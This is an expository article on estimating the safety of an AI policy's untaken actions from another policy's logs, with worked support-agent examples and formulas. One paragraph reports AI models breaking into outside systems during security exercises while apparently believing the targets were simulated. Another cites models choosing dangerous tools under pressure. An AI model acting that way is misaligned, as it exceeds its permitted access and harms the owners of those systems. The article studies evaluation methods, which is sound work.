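# Judging the safety of actions and situations a policy never chooses

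## What it means to judge an action nobody took

A policy is a rule that gives an action for each situation. The rule may involve chance, so a policy might answer a certain kind of letter with 90% probability and otherwise ignore it. A doctor's prescribing habits are a policy, and so is a language model together with its prompt and tools. A policy's record contains only the actions it took in the situations it met. Its safety also depends on what it would do in other situations, and on what would follow from actions it hasn't taken. Three groups of researchers have studied these questions, mostly separately. Statisticians use the records of an old policy to estimate how a new one would do. People who test AI systems put a model into situations it has not faced, or question it about them. Decision theorists study how an agent can reason soundly about options it is going to reject.

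### A support agent and its successor

Suppose a company runs a customer-support agent built on a language model. The agent can answer a request, pass it to a person, or delete the customer's account. Of the 1,000 requests in its log, it answered 900 and passed on 100. It never deleted an account. A proposed successor would answer 50% of such requests, pass on 45%, and delete the account in the other 5%. The company wants to know whether the successor is safe before any customer uses it.

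The older agent is the logging policy, because its actions produced the records. The successor, whose safety is in question, is the target policy. Some authors call these the "behaviour policy" and the "evaluation policy". Off-policy evaluation uses the logging policy's records to estimate how the target policy would do. *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (Douglas, Persson and Provost, 2026) gives the example of a streaming service that wants to know how a new recommendation system would perform, but has only its users' reactions to the old one.

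The log's usefulness depends on overlap, the condition that the logging policy has some chance of taking any action the target policy might take in the same situation. Overlap still holds if the older agent also takes actions its successor never would. In the example, overlap holds for answering and passing on but fails for deletion. Khan, Saveski and Ugander (2024), in *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap*, treat this failure as a problem that more data of the same kind cannot fix. When the logging policy gives an action zero probability, we can put limits on the result only by adding an assumption, such as that similar situations have similar outcomes.

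Overlap depends on how likely the older agent is to take an action, not on whether the action appears in its log. If an agent deletes one account per 10,000 requests, a log of 1,000 requests would contain no deletions about nine times in ten. The example assumes the older agent's probability of deletion is exactly zero. The company could have created overlap by making the older agent sometimes act at random, but that would have meant deleting some customers' accounts to see what happened. Khan and colleagues note that such randomising can be ethically or financially prohibitive when some actions are undesirable, so overlap tends to be missing for the actions whose safety is most in doubt.

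### Two questions

The successor would delete 5% of accounts, which is a fact about what the policy would do in a particular situation. The consequences of a deletion, such as lost data or lost customers, are facts about the world. They are what would follow if the action were taken. A person can know either kind of fact without the other. An engineer can run the successor on old requests with the delete tool disconnected and count how often it tries to use it, without learning anything about the harm a deletion does. A manager who has spent years cleaning up after wrongful deletions knows that harm well, but has no idea how often the successor would cause it.

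Both answers enter into the value of a policy, which Douglas and colleagues define as its average reward over the situations that arise and the actions it picks in them. For a finite list of situations $x$ and actions $a$, that is

$$V(\pi)=\sum_x p(x)\sum_a \pi(a\mid x)\,\mu(a,x).$$

Here $p(x)$ is how often situation $x$ arises, $\pi(a\mid x)$ is the probability that the policy takes action $a$ there, and $\mu(a,x)$ is the average result when it does. If the result is 1 for harm and 0 for no harm, $V$ is the policy's rate of harm. The support log gives no $\mu$ for deletion, and no $\pi$ for the successor, because the successor's choices did not produce the log. And if no customer in the log was, for example, locked out by a former partner who knew the password, the log contains no evidence about that situation, even if it becomes common next year.

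What a policy would do is also different from what it could do. *PropensityBench* (2025) tested whether models choose dangerous tools under pressure. It found that their inclination to do so was largely unrelated to general capability, and that more capable models were not inherently safer.

The two questions become harder to separate when a policy acts many times in a row. If the support agent first asks the customer for a password, that request partly determines the situation it faces next, and a successor that starts differently will reach situations that aren't in the log. *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) describes this problem for agents built on language models, where averaging over the old agent's runs gives a severely biased estimate of the new agent's performance. It proposes training a second model to imitate the environment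 and running the new agent inside that model, so the estimate depends on how accurate the imitation is.

### Observing, forcing and looking back

The phrase "what would follow" is ambiguous, as hospital figures from the 1980s show. *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* (Bottou, Peters and colleagues, 2012), which is about advertising on the search engine Bing, describes a comparison of open surgery for kidney stones with removal through a small puncture in the skin.

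| Success rate | All patients | Small stones | Large stones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open surgery | 78% (273 of 350) | 93% (81 of 87) | 73% (192 of 263) |
| Puncture | 83% (289 of 350) | 87% (234 of 270) | 69% (55 of 80) |

The puncture does better overall but worse within each group of patients. Doctors had mostly chosen it for small stones, which are less serious, so its patients started with better prospects.

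*Observing* that a patient had the puncture is therefore good news, partly because it suggests a small stone. If a hospital *forced* the puncture on everyone, having it would no longer suggest that. Applying each treatment's success rates for small and large stones to the whole mix of 700 patients (357 with small stones, 343 with large) gives about 78% for the puncture and about 83% for surgery, the reverse of the original overall figures. This correction depends on the assumption that nothing besides stone size influenced both the doctors' choice and the outcome. Assigning treatments at random removes the need for the assumption, because a coin toss is unrelated to the patient's condition.

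Sometimes the data don't include the factor that influenced the choice. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (Park and Lee, 2026) describes an artificial clinic where doctors choose treatments by patients' age, which the analyst cannot see. In the clinic's records, nobody given one of the treatments recovers, yet giving it to all patients would cure 40% of them, more than the other treatment would. The support log could mislead in the same way if the older agent passed its hardest requests on. A poor outcome for those 100 customers would then be weak evidence against passing requests on.

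*Looking back* is harder still. An example is asking whether surgery would have worked for a patient with a large stone whose puncture failed. Suppose the rates for large stones are exactly right, so that out of 100 such patients surgery would succeed in 73 and the puncture in 69. Surgery might work for all 69 patients the puncture would cure and for 4 of the 31 it would not. Or it might work for all 31 and for 42 of the 69. The figures in the table are the same in both cases, and even a perfect randomised trial could not distinguish them, because nobody can see both treatments tried on the same patient in the same condition. The chance that surgery would have worked for this patient could therefore be anywhere from 4 in 31 to 100%.

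Park and Lee, following the computer scientist Judea Pearl, call these three levels seeing, doing and imagining. Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, start from a similar question, whether clinicians could have avoided a death in hospital. They show that even if we know exactly what each action leads to on average, several underlying mechanisms could still fit, and these give different answers about a single past episode. Choosing among them requires an assumption that data cannot test. A common one is monotonicity, under which an option that is better on average is never worse for any individual. For the kidney patient, it would give the answer 4 in 31.

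Researchers disagree about whether a decision ever needs such an answer. Both sides use the example of a drug trial in which 49% of patients recover with the drug and 21% without it. *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals* (2023) calculates that the share of patients who recover only because of the drug could be anywhere from 28% to 49%, and the share whom it prevents from recovering could be anywhere from 0% to 21%. These ranges matter to a doctor who gives extra weight to harm, but not to one who cares only about the average gain of 28 percentage points. *Probabilities of Causation in Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2026) considers a rule under which the average gain must exceed twice the probability of harm. Treatment then requires that probability to be below 14%, which the trial alone cannot establish. Critics of the rule reply that it implicitly treats withholding the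 drug as the default from which to measure harm.

Averages under forcing are largely enough for comparing one policy with another. Bottou and colleagues restrict themselves to such averages because a randomised experiment can measure them. So the company can in principle compare the two support agents' rates of harm without looking back. It would have to look back if a customer whose account the successor had deleted asked whether the older agent would have kept it.

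Forcing is easy to confuse with looking back in language models, because anyone with access can run them again. Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024) point out in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* that altering a model and sampling from it produces fresh text, unrelated to any earlier output. Working out what a given sentence would have been under the alteration also requires holding fixed the random draws that produced it, and different assumptions about how those draws work yield different sentences even though the model's probabilities stay the same. Researchers who resample, restarting a model from some point in a transcript and drawing new continuations, therefore learn how often the model would do something from that point on, but they do not reconstruct the particular run that went wrong.

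### Who is judging

An evaluator who has only records works on the question of consequences. The usual tool is the importance weight, which is the target policy's probability of a recorded action divided by the logging policy's. It makes each recorded outcome count for more or less. Bottou and colleagues contrast this reweighting with replaying, which means feeding old inputs to the new system and scoring its outputs. Replaying suits an image classifier because the correct label of every picture is on file, so any answer can be marked. In general, it requires knowing every step between the changed part of the system and the measured result. Reweighting does without most of that knowledge, but it requires that the logging policy acted partly at random and with overlap. It also needs the target policy's probabilities as an input, and the support log could not have supplied the figures of 50%,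 45% and 5%.

To find out what a model would have done, an evaluator has to be able to run it. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI took real conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next reply. This shows what the new model would say at that point. The simulation stops after one turn, so it may miss how users would have adapted to the reply, or what would have happened to the files and accounts the model's tools touch.

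Even for plain text, an evaluator can have a model's reply without knowing how good it is. *OTROPE* (Xiang, Zhang and Cai, 2026) studies the common case where people have graded a limited number of an old model's answers and none of the new model's. The evaluator can run the new model to get its answers, but still has to estimate their quality without grades, a problem much like estimating from records.

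Rerunning a model can also show that an interpretation of its recorded behavior was wrong. In July 2026 Anthropic reported that its Claude models had broken into outside systems during security exercises, apparently believing that the targets were simulated. Anthropic based this interpretation on the models' written reasoning, and later conceded that it had relied on that reasoning too heavily. When it reran the most serious case with edited evidence, clearer signs that the target was real did not meaningfully change what the model did until the evidence became unambiguous.

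The remaining judge is the agent itself, which must work out the results of every option to choose well, though it will take only one. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) argues that this is counterfactual reasoning in the full sense, carried out before the agent acts. Both questions come up here too. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) distinguish action counterfactuals, which concern what would result from a different action, from observation counterfactuals, which concern a world where the agent had seen something else.

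A card game shows why an agent should care about situations it is not in. Alice draws a high or a low card at random and may show it to Bob, who then states his probability $p$ that it is high. Alice loses $p^2$ dollars. If she shows a low card, she loses nothing. But Bob understands how she thinks, so if her policy is to show low cards, he will know that a hidden card is high, and she will lose a dollar. She loses 50 cents on average if she shows low cards, and 25 cents if she never shows a card. What she would do with a low card therefore affects how much she loses when she holds a high one.

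Action counterfactuals can fail when an agent can predict its own actions. The standard way to value an action uses the probability of each result given that action, which requires dividing by the probability of the action. If an agent is certain that it will not delete an account, deletion has probability zero, and the calculation gives zero divided by zero. Agents that reason by logical proof can do worse. They can prove that an action has a low value only because the proof itself makes them reject the action, which is called a spurious counterfactual. An outside evaluator using the support log would also have to divide by zero, because the importance weight for a deletion would be the successor's 5% divided by the older agent's 0%.

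## Estimating a new policy from another policy's records

The support log contains no deletions, but it covers the other 95% of what the successor would do. Suppose the company's staff reviewed the 1,000 requests and found harm in 18 of the 900 that the older agent answered and in 1 of the 100 that it handed over to a person. The older agent's harm rate would then be 19 in 1,000, or 1.9%. The successor would answer fewer requests and hand over more, so its harm rate would differ from 1.9% even if each kind of action kept the same risk.

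### Weighting the records

In a situation $x$, the successor's average result is the sum over actions of $\pi(a\mid x)\,\mu(a,x)$. Multiplying and dividing each term by the older agent's probability, $\pi_0(a\mid x)$, changes nothing as long as that probability is not zero:

$$\sum_a \pi(a\mid x)\,\mu(a,x)=\sum_a \pi_0(a\mid x)\,\frac{\pi(a\mid x)}{\pi_0(a\mid x)}\,\mu(a,x).$$

The right-hand side is an average over the actions the *older* agent takes, with each result multiplied by its importance weight. The log is a sample of those actions. An evaluator can therefore estimate the successor's value by multiplying each recorded result $r_i$ by its weight $w_i$ and averaging over the $n$ records:

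$$\hat V_{\text{IW}}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n w_i\,r_i,\qquad w_i=\frac{\pi(a_i\mid x_i)}{\pi_0(a_i\mid x_i)}.$$

In the example, an answer has a weight of 0.50/0.90, or 0.556, and a hand-over has a weight of 0.45/0.10, or 4.5. The 18 harmful answers therefore count as 10 harms and the one harmful hand-over counts as 4.5, for a total of 14.5 harms per 1,000 requests, or 1.45%. The example uses the same probabilities for every request, but in a real log the probabilities, and so the weights, would vary.

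Statisticians call this estimate unbiased, which means that its average over many such logs would equal the true value. That holds if there is overlap, if the probabilities are correct, and if no hidden factor influenced both the older agent's choices and the results. A single log can still mislead. The 100 hand-overs are a tenth of the records but carry nearly half the total weight, 450 out of 950. The effective sample size is a common measure of how much precision this costs:

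$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}=\frac{950^2}{2303}\approx 392.$$

The 1,000 weighted records provide about as much information as 392 records of the successor's own behavior. Even that figure is too high here, because the formula doesn't include how rare harm is. The estimate would have been 1.0% if the one harmed hand-over customer had not been harmed, and 1.9%, the same as the older agent's rate, if one more had been.

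The probabilities must also be correct. Dudík, Erhan and colleagues (2015) note in *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization* that website operators usually know their past policy well, but that engineering constraints rarely let them know it perfectly. If the company wrongly believed the older agent's probabilities were 80% for answering and 20% for handing over, the weights would be 0.625 and 2.25 and the estimate would be 1.35%. Someone would notice the error in a log this simple, because only 10% of requests were hand-overs. The mistake is much harder to spot when every request has its own probabilities.

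### Predicting results with a model

Instead of weighting the records, an analyst can fit a model $\hat r(x,a)$ that predicts the result of each action in each situation, and then average its predictions over the successor's choices. Dudík and colleagues call this the direct method:

$$\hat V_{\text{DM}}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\sum_a \pi(a\mid x_i)\,\hat r(x_i,a).$$

The model-based estimate needs no logging probabilities and involves no large weights, so it varies less from log to log. But the model's predictions have to be right for the actions the successor would take. Analysts usually fit the model without reference to the successor, so it may be most accurate for actions the successor would rarely take. Suppose a poor model predicts a 3% chance of harm for both answers and hand-overs. The estimate for those two actions would be 2.85%, almost double the figure from weighting.

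Jiang and Li (2015) add in *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* that an analyst generally cannot measure this kind of error from the data. They argue that training a policy may require strong assumptions, but that every assumption made in evaluating one makes the result less credible.

The doubly robust estimate combines the two methods. It starts from the model's predictions and uses the weighted records to correct them:

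$$\hat V_{\text{DR}}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\Big[\sum_a \pi(a\mid x_i)\,\hat r(x_i,a)+w_i\big(r_i-\hat r(x_i,a_i)\big)\Big].$$

The poor model predicts 27 harmful answers and 3 harmful hand-overs, but the log has 18 and 1. The differences are 9 and 2, and weighting them gives 5 and 9. The correction is the sum, 14 harms per 1,000, which lowers the estimate from 2.85% to 1.45%. The table shows each method's estimate for answers and hand-overs together, with the correct weights and with those from the mistaken 80/20 split.

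| Method | Correct weights | Mistaken weights |
|---|---|---|
| Weighting alone | 1.45% | 1.35% |
| Accurate model alone | 1.45% | 1.45% |
| Poor model alone | 2.85% | 2.85% |
| Doubly robust, accurate model | 1.45% | 1.45% |
| Doubly robust, poor model | 1.45% | 1.84% |

The doubly robust estimate is right if either the model or the weights are right. Dudík and colleagues prove that its bias is the average, over the target policy's actions, of a product of two errors:

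$$\text{bias}=\Big|\,\mathbb E_\pi\big[(1-\varrho)\,\Delta\big]\Big|.$$

Here $\Delta$ is the model's prediction minus the true average result, and $\varrho$ is the true logging probability divided by the assumed one. If either the predictions or the assumed probabilities are correct everywhere, the bias is zero. If both have errors, the combined estimate can be worse than one of its parts. In the bottom row of the table, its error is larger than that of weighting alone.

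Dudík and colleagues tested the methods on nine public datasets of 214 to 20,000 labeled examples. Because they had the correct label for every example, they could compute a classifier's true error rate. To imitate a log, they then drew a label at random for each example and kept only whether it was right. Over 500 repetitions, weighting and the doubly robust estimate both centered on the true error rate, and the doubly robust estimate varied less. The linear model alone had a much larger bias. The test favored the methods that use weights, because drawing labels at random guaranteed overlap and the researchers knew the exact probabilities.

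The gain in precision depends on how well the model predicts which cases will go wrong. In the support example, even a perfect model of the average rates lowers the standard error, a measure of how much an estimate varies by chance, only from 0.506 to 0.505 percentage points. The model predicts a 2% risk for every answer, so it doesn't distinguish the 18 harmful answers from the rest. For rare harms that nobody can foresee, the second chance to be right matters more than the reduction in noise.

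### The action with no weight

These calculations use no evidence about deletion. The log has no deletions to weight, so the division by zero never occurs, and a program that computes the weighted average returns 1.45% without warning.

The average weight gives a clue that overlap is incomplete. With full overlap it would be close to 1, but here it is 0.95, and the missing 0.05 is the probability of deletion. Analysts often divide by the total weight instead of the number of records, which Jiang and Li recommend because it reduces variance while adding only a little bias. In this log, that would hide the clue and give an estimate of 14.5/950, or 1.53%, which assumes that deletions are exactly as harmful as the successor's other actions. The doubly robust estimate doesn't fix the missing overlap either. As *DOLCE* (Tamano, 2025) points out, its bias then depends on the model's error for the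 actions the log lacks, where there are no records to correct the model.

If $h$ is the unknown share of deletions that do harm, the successor's total harm rate is

$$1.45\%+5\%\times h.$$

We know only that $h$ lies between 0 and 1, so the total lies between 1.45% and 6.45%. The economist Charles Manski developed this kind of reasoning for treatment effects in 1990, and statisticians call such limits Manski bounds. Calculating them requires only the lowest and highest possible results. The gap between the bounds is the probability that the target policy takes an uncovered action, multiplied by the range of possible results. A log of ten million requests would let us estimate the 1.45% more precisely but leave the gap at 5 percentage points.

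A wide range can still help with a decision. The successor would do less harm than the older agent if $1.45\%+5\%\times h$ is below 1.9%, which requires that fewer than 9% of deletions do harm. The company cannot determine from the log whether that is true, but a manager who has dealt with wrongful deletions elsewhere may well have an informed view on whether the figure is nearer 1% or 50%.

The estimate also depends on whether the evaluator counts harmful or harmless outcomes. Weighting the 882 harmless answers and 99 harmless hand-overs instead of the harmful ones gives a result of 93.55% harmless, which suggests a harm rate of 6.45%. Both calculations give the missing action a score of zero, so counting harms treats every deletion as harmless, while counting harmless outcomes treats every deletion as harmful. Counting harmless outcomes is therefore the more cautious choice when a log may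 have gaps.

A tiny logging probability is not much better than zero. If the older agent deleted one account per 10,000 requests, a deletion would have a weight of 500. A typical log would still contain no deletions and give the same 1.45% estimate as before. Most logs with any deletions would have just one, which would add 50 percentage points to the estimate if it did harm and nothing if it did not. The estimate is unbiased because these errors average out over many logs, but the company has only one log.

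### Borrowing from similar cases

Khan, Saveski and Ugander narrow Manski's bounds by assuming that similar situations have similar average results. Khan and colleagues first split the target policy's value into a covered part, which they estimate with weights, and an uncovered part, which they can only bound. For a given action, they then assume that the average result cannot change faster than some rate $L$ as the situation changes:

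$$|\mu(x_1)-\mu(x_2)|\le L\,d(x_1,x_2),$$

where $d$ measures how different two situations are. Mathematicians call this a Lipschitz condition. Every covered situation $x_j$ then limits the result in an uncovered situation $x$, and the tightest limits are

$$\max_j\big[\hat\mu(x_j)-L\,d(x,x_j)\big]\;\le\;\mu(x)\;\le\;\min_j\big[\hat\mu(x_j)+L\,d(x,x_j)\big].$$

Suppose a different older agent could delete accounts that had been idle for at least 12 months, and 2% of its deletions at the 12-month mark did harm. Its successor would also delete accounts that had been idle for 9 months. If the risk changes by at most 1 percentage point per month, the harm rate at 9 months is at most 5%, whereas Manski's upper bound is 100%. If the risk can change by 4 points per month, the upper bound rises from 5% to 14%. The method doesn't help with the agent in the main example, because that agent has never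 deleted an account and there are no similar cases to use.

The assumption could also be false. Many customers might use the service only about once every ten months, to prepare a tax return. Deleting accounts after 9 months would then remove theirs just before they came back, and the true harm rate might be 30%. The bounds would still be 0% to 5%, and nothing in the log would show the mistake.

Khan and colleagues tested how the choice of $L$ affects the bounds, using a dataset of 1,299 yeast examples in four classes. An action is a guess at the class, and the result is 1 if the guess is right. The logging policy was the same as the target policy except that it never made guesses to which the target policy gave a probability below 5%. With $L=1$, the interval contained the true value (give or take 0.01) in 41% of trials with 1,000 records and in none with 3,000 or more. With $L=2$, it contained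 the true value in 86% of trials with 5,000 records but only 10% with 10,000. By that point, outcomes in the covered region were usually changing faster than the assumption allowed, so no valid bounds existed. With $L=3$, the share of trials in which the interval contained the true value reached 97%.

In that experiment, more data exposed the false assumption because the covered cases contradicted it. The tax customers are a harder problem because the sudden change happens only where there are no records. Khan and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. The covered cases give a minimum for $L$, but results could change much faster elsewhere, and choosing a larger value takes judgment about the particular problem.

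When the assumption is reasonable, it can narrow the bounds a lot. In a second test, Khan and colleagues used one hour of visits to Yahoo's front page in May 2009, when the site picked its featured article at random. They discarded records to imitate a policy that never showed certain articles to certain users. Then they estimated how often people would click under four less restrictive policies, for which between 4.3% and 16.8% of visits lacked overlap. With $L=1$ the bounds were 73.5% to 91.5% narrower than Manski's. Because Yahoo had shown articles at random, they could check their estimates against the original data. A model's predictions alone were too optimistic, while for the larger values of $L$ the bounds consistently overlapped with the confidence interval from the random data.

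They advise the evaluator to decide what standard a policy must meet and then find how large $L$ can be before the guarantee fails, rather than settle on one value of $L$ in advance. One of the Yahoo policies was sure to get at least a 4.5% click rate if $L$ was no more than 0.5. People who know the site can then debate whether 0.5 is plausible, much as the support company could debate the figure of 9% for deletions.

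Tamano proposes a different assumption for gaps that come from safety rules. An agent might delete accounts only for customers who have proved their identity that day. Among customers who looked the same last month, some have since proved their identity and some haven't, so the probability of deletion given last month's information is above zero. *DOLCE* calculates weights from that earlier information, but it also assumes that the prediction model's errors don't depend on the current situation, given the earlier situation and the action. Here, the model would have to be equally wrong about deletions for verified and unverified customers. The company introduced the rule because it expected deletions for unverified customers to turn out differently, so this assumption is hard to accept.

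### Evaluating a different policy

The company could instead evaluate a policy that the log does cover, by removing the successor's delete tool and having the agent hand over the requests it would have used the tool for. The modified agent would answer 50% of requests and hand over 50%. Its estimated harm rate would be 1.5%, with no gap for deletion. The effective sample size would fall from 392 to 360, because the estimate would depend even more on the 100 hand-overs in the log.

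This works only if the company releases the modified agent, because the 1.5% figure does not apply to the agent with its delete tool. The modified agent also loses the benefits of deletion, such as closing an account promptly when its owner asks, and it sends more work to the staff. Its own log won't contain any deletions either, so a year later the company will know no more about them than it does now. An agent that learns to avoid everything it has not tried may likewise never learn what those actions would do.

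A milder change is to mix the two policies, for example by tossing a coin for each request to decide which agent handles it. Jiang and Li used such mixtures in their experiments and observed that a larger share of the old policy tends to make evaluation easier but the new policy more conservative. An even mixture of the two support agents would delete 2.5% of accounts. Its harm rate would lie between 1.68% and 4.18%, and the effective sample size would rise to about 731. Mixing halves the gap between these bounds but doesn't eliminate it, because the mixture still takes an action that is missing from the log.

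### How sure the estimate is

A company deciding whether to release an agent needs more than a single estimate of its performance. *High-Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) proposes a way to compute a lower confidence bound on a policy's expected return from another policy's records. Their companion paper, *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, turns this into a procedure for choosing policies. The user sets a minimum performance and a tolerance $\delta$, and the procedure returns a policy below the minimum with probability at most $\delta$. If the company is estimating a rate of harm, it needs an upper bound instead.

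The simplest such bound comes from Hoeffding's inequality. If the weighted results lie within a range of width $b$, the average of $n$ of them is, with probability at least $1-\delta$, no further from its true value than

$$b\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

In the support log, the largest possible weighted harm is 4.5. At 95% confidence, the formula gives a margin of 19.3 percentage points on either side of 1.45%, which is too wide to be useful. *Safe Exploration for Optimizing Contextual Bandits* (2020) uses an empirical Bernstein inequality, which accounts for how much the weighted results vary. For the support log, this reduces the margin to about 6.1 points. After adding the 5 points for deletion, the company could be 95% confident that the successor's harm rate is below roughly 12.6%. This guarantee is valid but probably wouldn't persuade anyone to release the successor.

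Jiang and Li report that strict intervals are usually too pessimistic, so people use approximations based on the bell curve. Here the approximation gives a margin of only 1 percentage point, for a range of about 0.5% to 2.4% before deletion. This range relies too much on one harmful hand-over. If hand-overs really harmed 4% of customers, the harm rate for the two covered actions would be 2.8%, above the top of the range. Yet 100 hand-overs would produce one harm or none about 9% of the time.

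*Bootstrapping with Models* (2016) describes the same dilemma in robotics, where exact bounds can require impractical amounts of data. One alternative is the bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the log. It needs less data, but it gives only approximate confidence and cannot draw kinds of events that the log does not contain.

How much caution is worthwhile depends on how bad the candidate policies might be, which an evaluator may not know when choosing how cautious to be. Jiang and Li studied this with Mountain Car, a standard simulated task in which an underpowered car has to climb out of a valley. Their procedure subtracted $C$ standard errors from each candidate's estimated value, chose the candidate with the highest result, and kept the old policy if no candidate beat it. When most candidates were good, $C=0$, or no caution, gave the best results. When they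 deliberately produced candidates that drove as badly as possible, smaller values of $C$ made the procedure less safe.

### Many steps

The support agent takes one action per request. An agent that books a trip or repairs a program takes many, and each one affects what it faces next. An evaluator can still weight whole records. The probability of a record is the product of the agent's probabilities for its actions and the world's probabilities for its responses. Dividing the target policy's version by the logging policy's cancels the world's part, which is the same in both:

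$$w_{1:H}=\prod_{t=1}^{H}\frac{\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_0(a_t\mid s_t)},$$

where $s_t$ is the situation at step $t$ and $H$ is the number of steps. The evaluator therefore doesn't need to know how the world works. The difficulty is that the weights multiply.

Suppose the logging policy chooses between two actions by a fair coin toss at each step, and the target policy always takes one particular action. Each step in a record has a weight of 2 if the action matches and 0 if it doesn't, and the record's weight is the product of its step weights. A 20-step record matches throughout with probability 1 in 1,048,576, and its weight is then 1,048,576. A log of 1,000 such records has about a 0.1% chance of containing even one match. The estimated harm rate is unbiased, but it will almost always be zero, and if the log contains one match and that record ended in harm, the estimate will be about 105,000%.

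This can happen even when the policies differ less. If the target policy chooses between the same two actions with probabilities 60% and 40%, a log of 1,000 records is worth about 456 after 20 steps, but only about 20 after 100 steps. *Breaking the Curse of Horizon* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2018) named this growth in variance the "curse of horizon".

One improvement is to weight each result using only the steps that came before it, since later actions cannot have affected it. This helps when results arrive throughout a task, but not when the harm becomes visible only at the end. Jiang and Li extended the doubly robust estimate to many steps by applying its correction at each step, working backward from the end of the record. In their 100-step Mountain Car tests, it was more accurate than weighting alone in all four comparisons.

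They also proved a limit on what any such improvement can achieve. They considered the case where the analyst makes no assumption about which parts of the past matter, so that a situation is the entire history up to that point. The variance of any unbiased estimate from a single record is then at least

$$\sum_{t=1}^{H+1}\mathbb E\Big[w_{1:t-1}^2\,\operatorname{Var}_t\big(V(s_t)\big)\Big].$$

$V(s_t)$ is the target policy's expected result from situation $s_t$ onward, and $\operatorname{Var}_t$ measures how much this expected result depends on chance in the world's latest response. In the coin-tossing example, the average of $w_{1:t}^2$ doubles with every step. The doubly robust estimate reaches this limit if its model of future results is perfect, so reducing the variance further would require extra knowledge about the world rather than a better formula.

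### Weighting situations instead of histories

An evaluator can use the fact that different histories can lead to the same situation. Liu and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that moves around a circle of places. Suppose the logging policy steps clockwise 90% of the time and the target policy steps counterclockwise 90% of the time. A counterclockwise step then has a weight of 9 and a clockwise step has a weight of 1/9, so the product of the weights varies enormously over a long record. But both policies visit every place equally often in the long run, so the evaluator needs only the weight of the latest step to estimate the target policy's average reward.

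In general two policies don't visit situations equally often, so Liu and colleagues use two factors. One is the ordinary weight for the action, and the other is the ratio of how often each policy visits the situation:

$$V(\pi)=\mathbb E_{\pi_0}\!\left[\frac{d_\pi(s)}{d_{\pi_0}(s)}\cdot\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi_0(a\mid s)}\cdot r\right].$$

Here $d_\pi(s)$ is the share of time that policy $\pi$ spends in situation $s$, and $V$ is the average reward per step. The formula doesn't multiply terms across time steps. But nobody has seen the target policy run, so the evaluator has to infer $d_\pi$ from the log.

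Liu and colleagues estimate the visit ratios with a consistency condition. Each recorded step that led to a situation $s'$ is given a value, which is the visit ratio of its starting situation multiplied by the weight of the action taken there. When the ratios are correct, the average of these values equals the visit ratio of $s'$, for every $s'$. A learning algorithm can search for ratios that satisfy this condition. The method requires the logging policy to visit every situation and the algorithm to be able to represent the correct ratios. *Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling* (2019) compares this approach with weighting whole records, but its analysis assumes an oracle supplies the ratios, so it leaves out the difficulty of estimating them.

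The approach also needs situations that recur. Places on a circle recur, but two long transcripts are rarely identical, and a language model's next action can depend on anything in its transcript. Zhang and Jiang (2025), in *Statistical Tractability of Off-policy Evaluation of History-dependent Policies in POMDPs*, explain that treating the whole history as the situation brings back the exponential growth. An evaluator can avoid this growth by summarizing the transcript, for instance as "customer verified, refund pending". But if the summary omits something that affects what happens next, the estimate can be wrong.

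### Proved limits over long horizons

Another hope was that a good description of situations would make long tasks manageable. Suppose $d$ numbers describe each combination of situation and action, and every policy's expected future result is exactly a weighted sum of those numbers. With only one step, ordinary regression then works well as long as the data covers all $d$ directions. Wang, Foster and Kakade (2020), in *What are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?*, proved that this is not enough for many steps. Even when the data covers every direction as evenly as possible, some problems require on the order of

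$$\left(\frac d2\right)^{H}$$

samples to estimate any policy's value to within a constant error. With 10 numbers and 20 steps, that is about 95 trillion.

Errors grow as the calculation works backward, because the estimate for each step is an input to the estimate for the step before it, and each stage can multiply the error. Wang and colleagues show that this can happen even in a small problem with two actions and, at each step, no more than a few situations for each of the $d$ numbers. Avoiding it requires either data that closely resembles what the target policy would encounter or much stronger assumptions about the description.

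Their proof concerns data made up of separate steps, each recording a situation, an action, a reward and the next situation. *Trajectory Data Suffices for Statistically Efficient Policy Evaluation in Fixed-Horizon Offline RL* (2025) shows that complete records, with the steps kept in order, allow efficient estimation under the same kind of linear description. It also assumes concentrability, a limit on how much more often a situation and action could occur together under any policy than in the data. This is a stronger form of overlap, and data from an agent that never deletes accounts would violate it.

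Zhang and Jiang give a simple proof of another limit, for policies that depend on the whole history. Again the logging policy chooses left or right by tossing a coin. Only the last action matters: left earns 1 and right earns 0. One target policy always goes left. A second does the same, except that it goes right at the last step if every earlier action was left. The two policies therefore behave identically in any history that contains a step to the right. Their values are 1 and 0, but an evaluator who checks only what they would do in the recorded histories will find no difference until the log contains an unbroken run to the left. For 20 actions, that again takes about a million records. Better knowledge of the world would not help, because the evaluator already knows exactly how it works.

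Running the two policies in a simulation of this world would reveal the difference immediately. Zhang and Jiang therefore analyze a method that learns a model of the world from the log and runs the target policy inside it, much as *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* proposes for language-model agents. They prove that, under certain conditions, the number of records the method needs does not grow exponentially with the number of steps. The logging policy must give every action a reasonable probability, and its records must cover the hidden states of the world well enough. The true world must be among the candidate models, and the agent's observations must reveal enough about the hidden state.

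Zhang and Jiang show that the condition about the true world requires more than a candidate model that produces exactly the same observations as the real world. In their counterexample, the method has to choose between two models that keep track of the entire history. One matches everything an agent could observe, and the other differs only after an unbroken run of steps to the right, which the target policy would take. If the logged steps were chosen by coin toss, the method cannot tell the models apart until the log contains that run, so the number of records needed again doubles with every step.

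## What tests show about situations they never sample

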